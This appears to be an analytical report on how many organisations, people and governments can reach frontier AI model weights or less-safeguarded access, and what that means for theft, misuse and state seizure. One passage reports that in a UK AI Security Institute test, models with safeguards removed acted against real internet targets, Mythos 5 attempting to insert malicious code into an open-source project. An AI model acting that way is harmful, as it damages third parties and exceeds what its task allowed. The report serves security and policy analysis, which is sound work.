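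A supplier can be the weak point for access to a model even if it never receives the weights. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview was used through a contractor's access. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route later the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it learned from an outside tip.

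### Which count matters

#### Theft

The most useful measures for theft are the number of separately controlled places where somebody could read the weights and the number of people who could reach them there. For both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, that means roughly one to eight organisations and perhaps 50 to 3,000 people, if Habryka's figures still hold. The number of customers matters little, because those who only query a model can't copy its weights. RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to misuse the model, so even a small chance of theft deserves attention.

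According to the August commentary, Anthropic reasons that stricter customer checks, limits on zero retention and defences against distillation all make it harder to use the model's abilities without safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. So p may rise as a developer tightens access, even if the number of copies doesn't change. Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, but redacted the caveats on six of them.

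#### Misuse by a legitimate holder

A legitimate user can misuse a model without having its weights, so the relevant count is the number of people who can query it with weaker safeguards or without monitoring for patterns of misuse. For Mythos 5.2, that count starts with the 100 to 2,000 approved organisations, whose versions block less cybersecurity work. The programme requires data retention, so their use is still monitored. Defense Access users must also switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, which should make stolen accounts less useful.

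The largest published figure concerns suppliers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from companies that collect human feedback on its models without the filters that block dangerous biological content. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those companies, took part in roughly 133 million exchanges, and a count of Anthropic's customers would have left them out. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed for 11 months. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it flagged 62 outside its deliberate safety tests and found no worrying misuse in them.

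A holder can also cause harm without meaning to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos 5 and other models with their safeguards removed and with internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, the models acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which included an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute was an authorised tester and did not intend to attack anyone, so the number of holders of models with reduced safeguards matters even if all of them are honest.

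#### A state that compels a host

The number of governments with power over a holder matters more here than the number of holders. Anthropic and the four other named companies that may have readable copies of Opus are all American, so one government could put pressure on all five. Adding another American host would increase the risk of theft but hardly change the US government's reach, while adding a foreign host could greatly increase a foreign government's reach.

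The US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off access, but it did not require anyone to hand over weights. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected a quick settlement and then another standoff "in six weeks", a timeline that proved too pessimistic.

The risk of seizure by foreign governments depends on the number of countries where police or soldiers could reach machines that hold the weights in readable form. This number could be large even if only Amazon and Google host the model, because both run data centres in many countries. Sealed copies in Turkey or Brazil would put the weights in more countries, but a government that seized one would also need the decryption key. The US government could order an American supplier to release the key or to approve altered software. Whether a court would uphold such an order is uncertain, but a seal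 that depends on the supplier's honesty offers the customer and the developer little protection against the supplier's own government.
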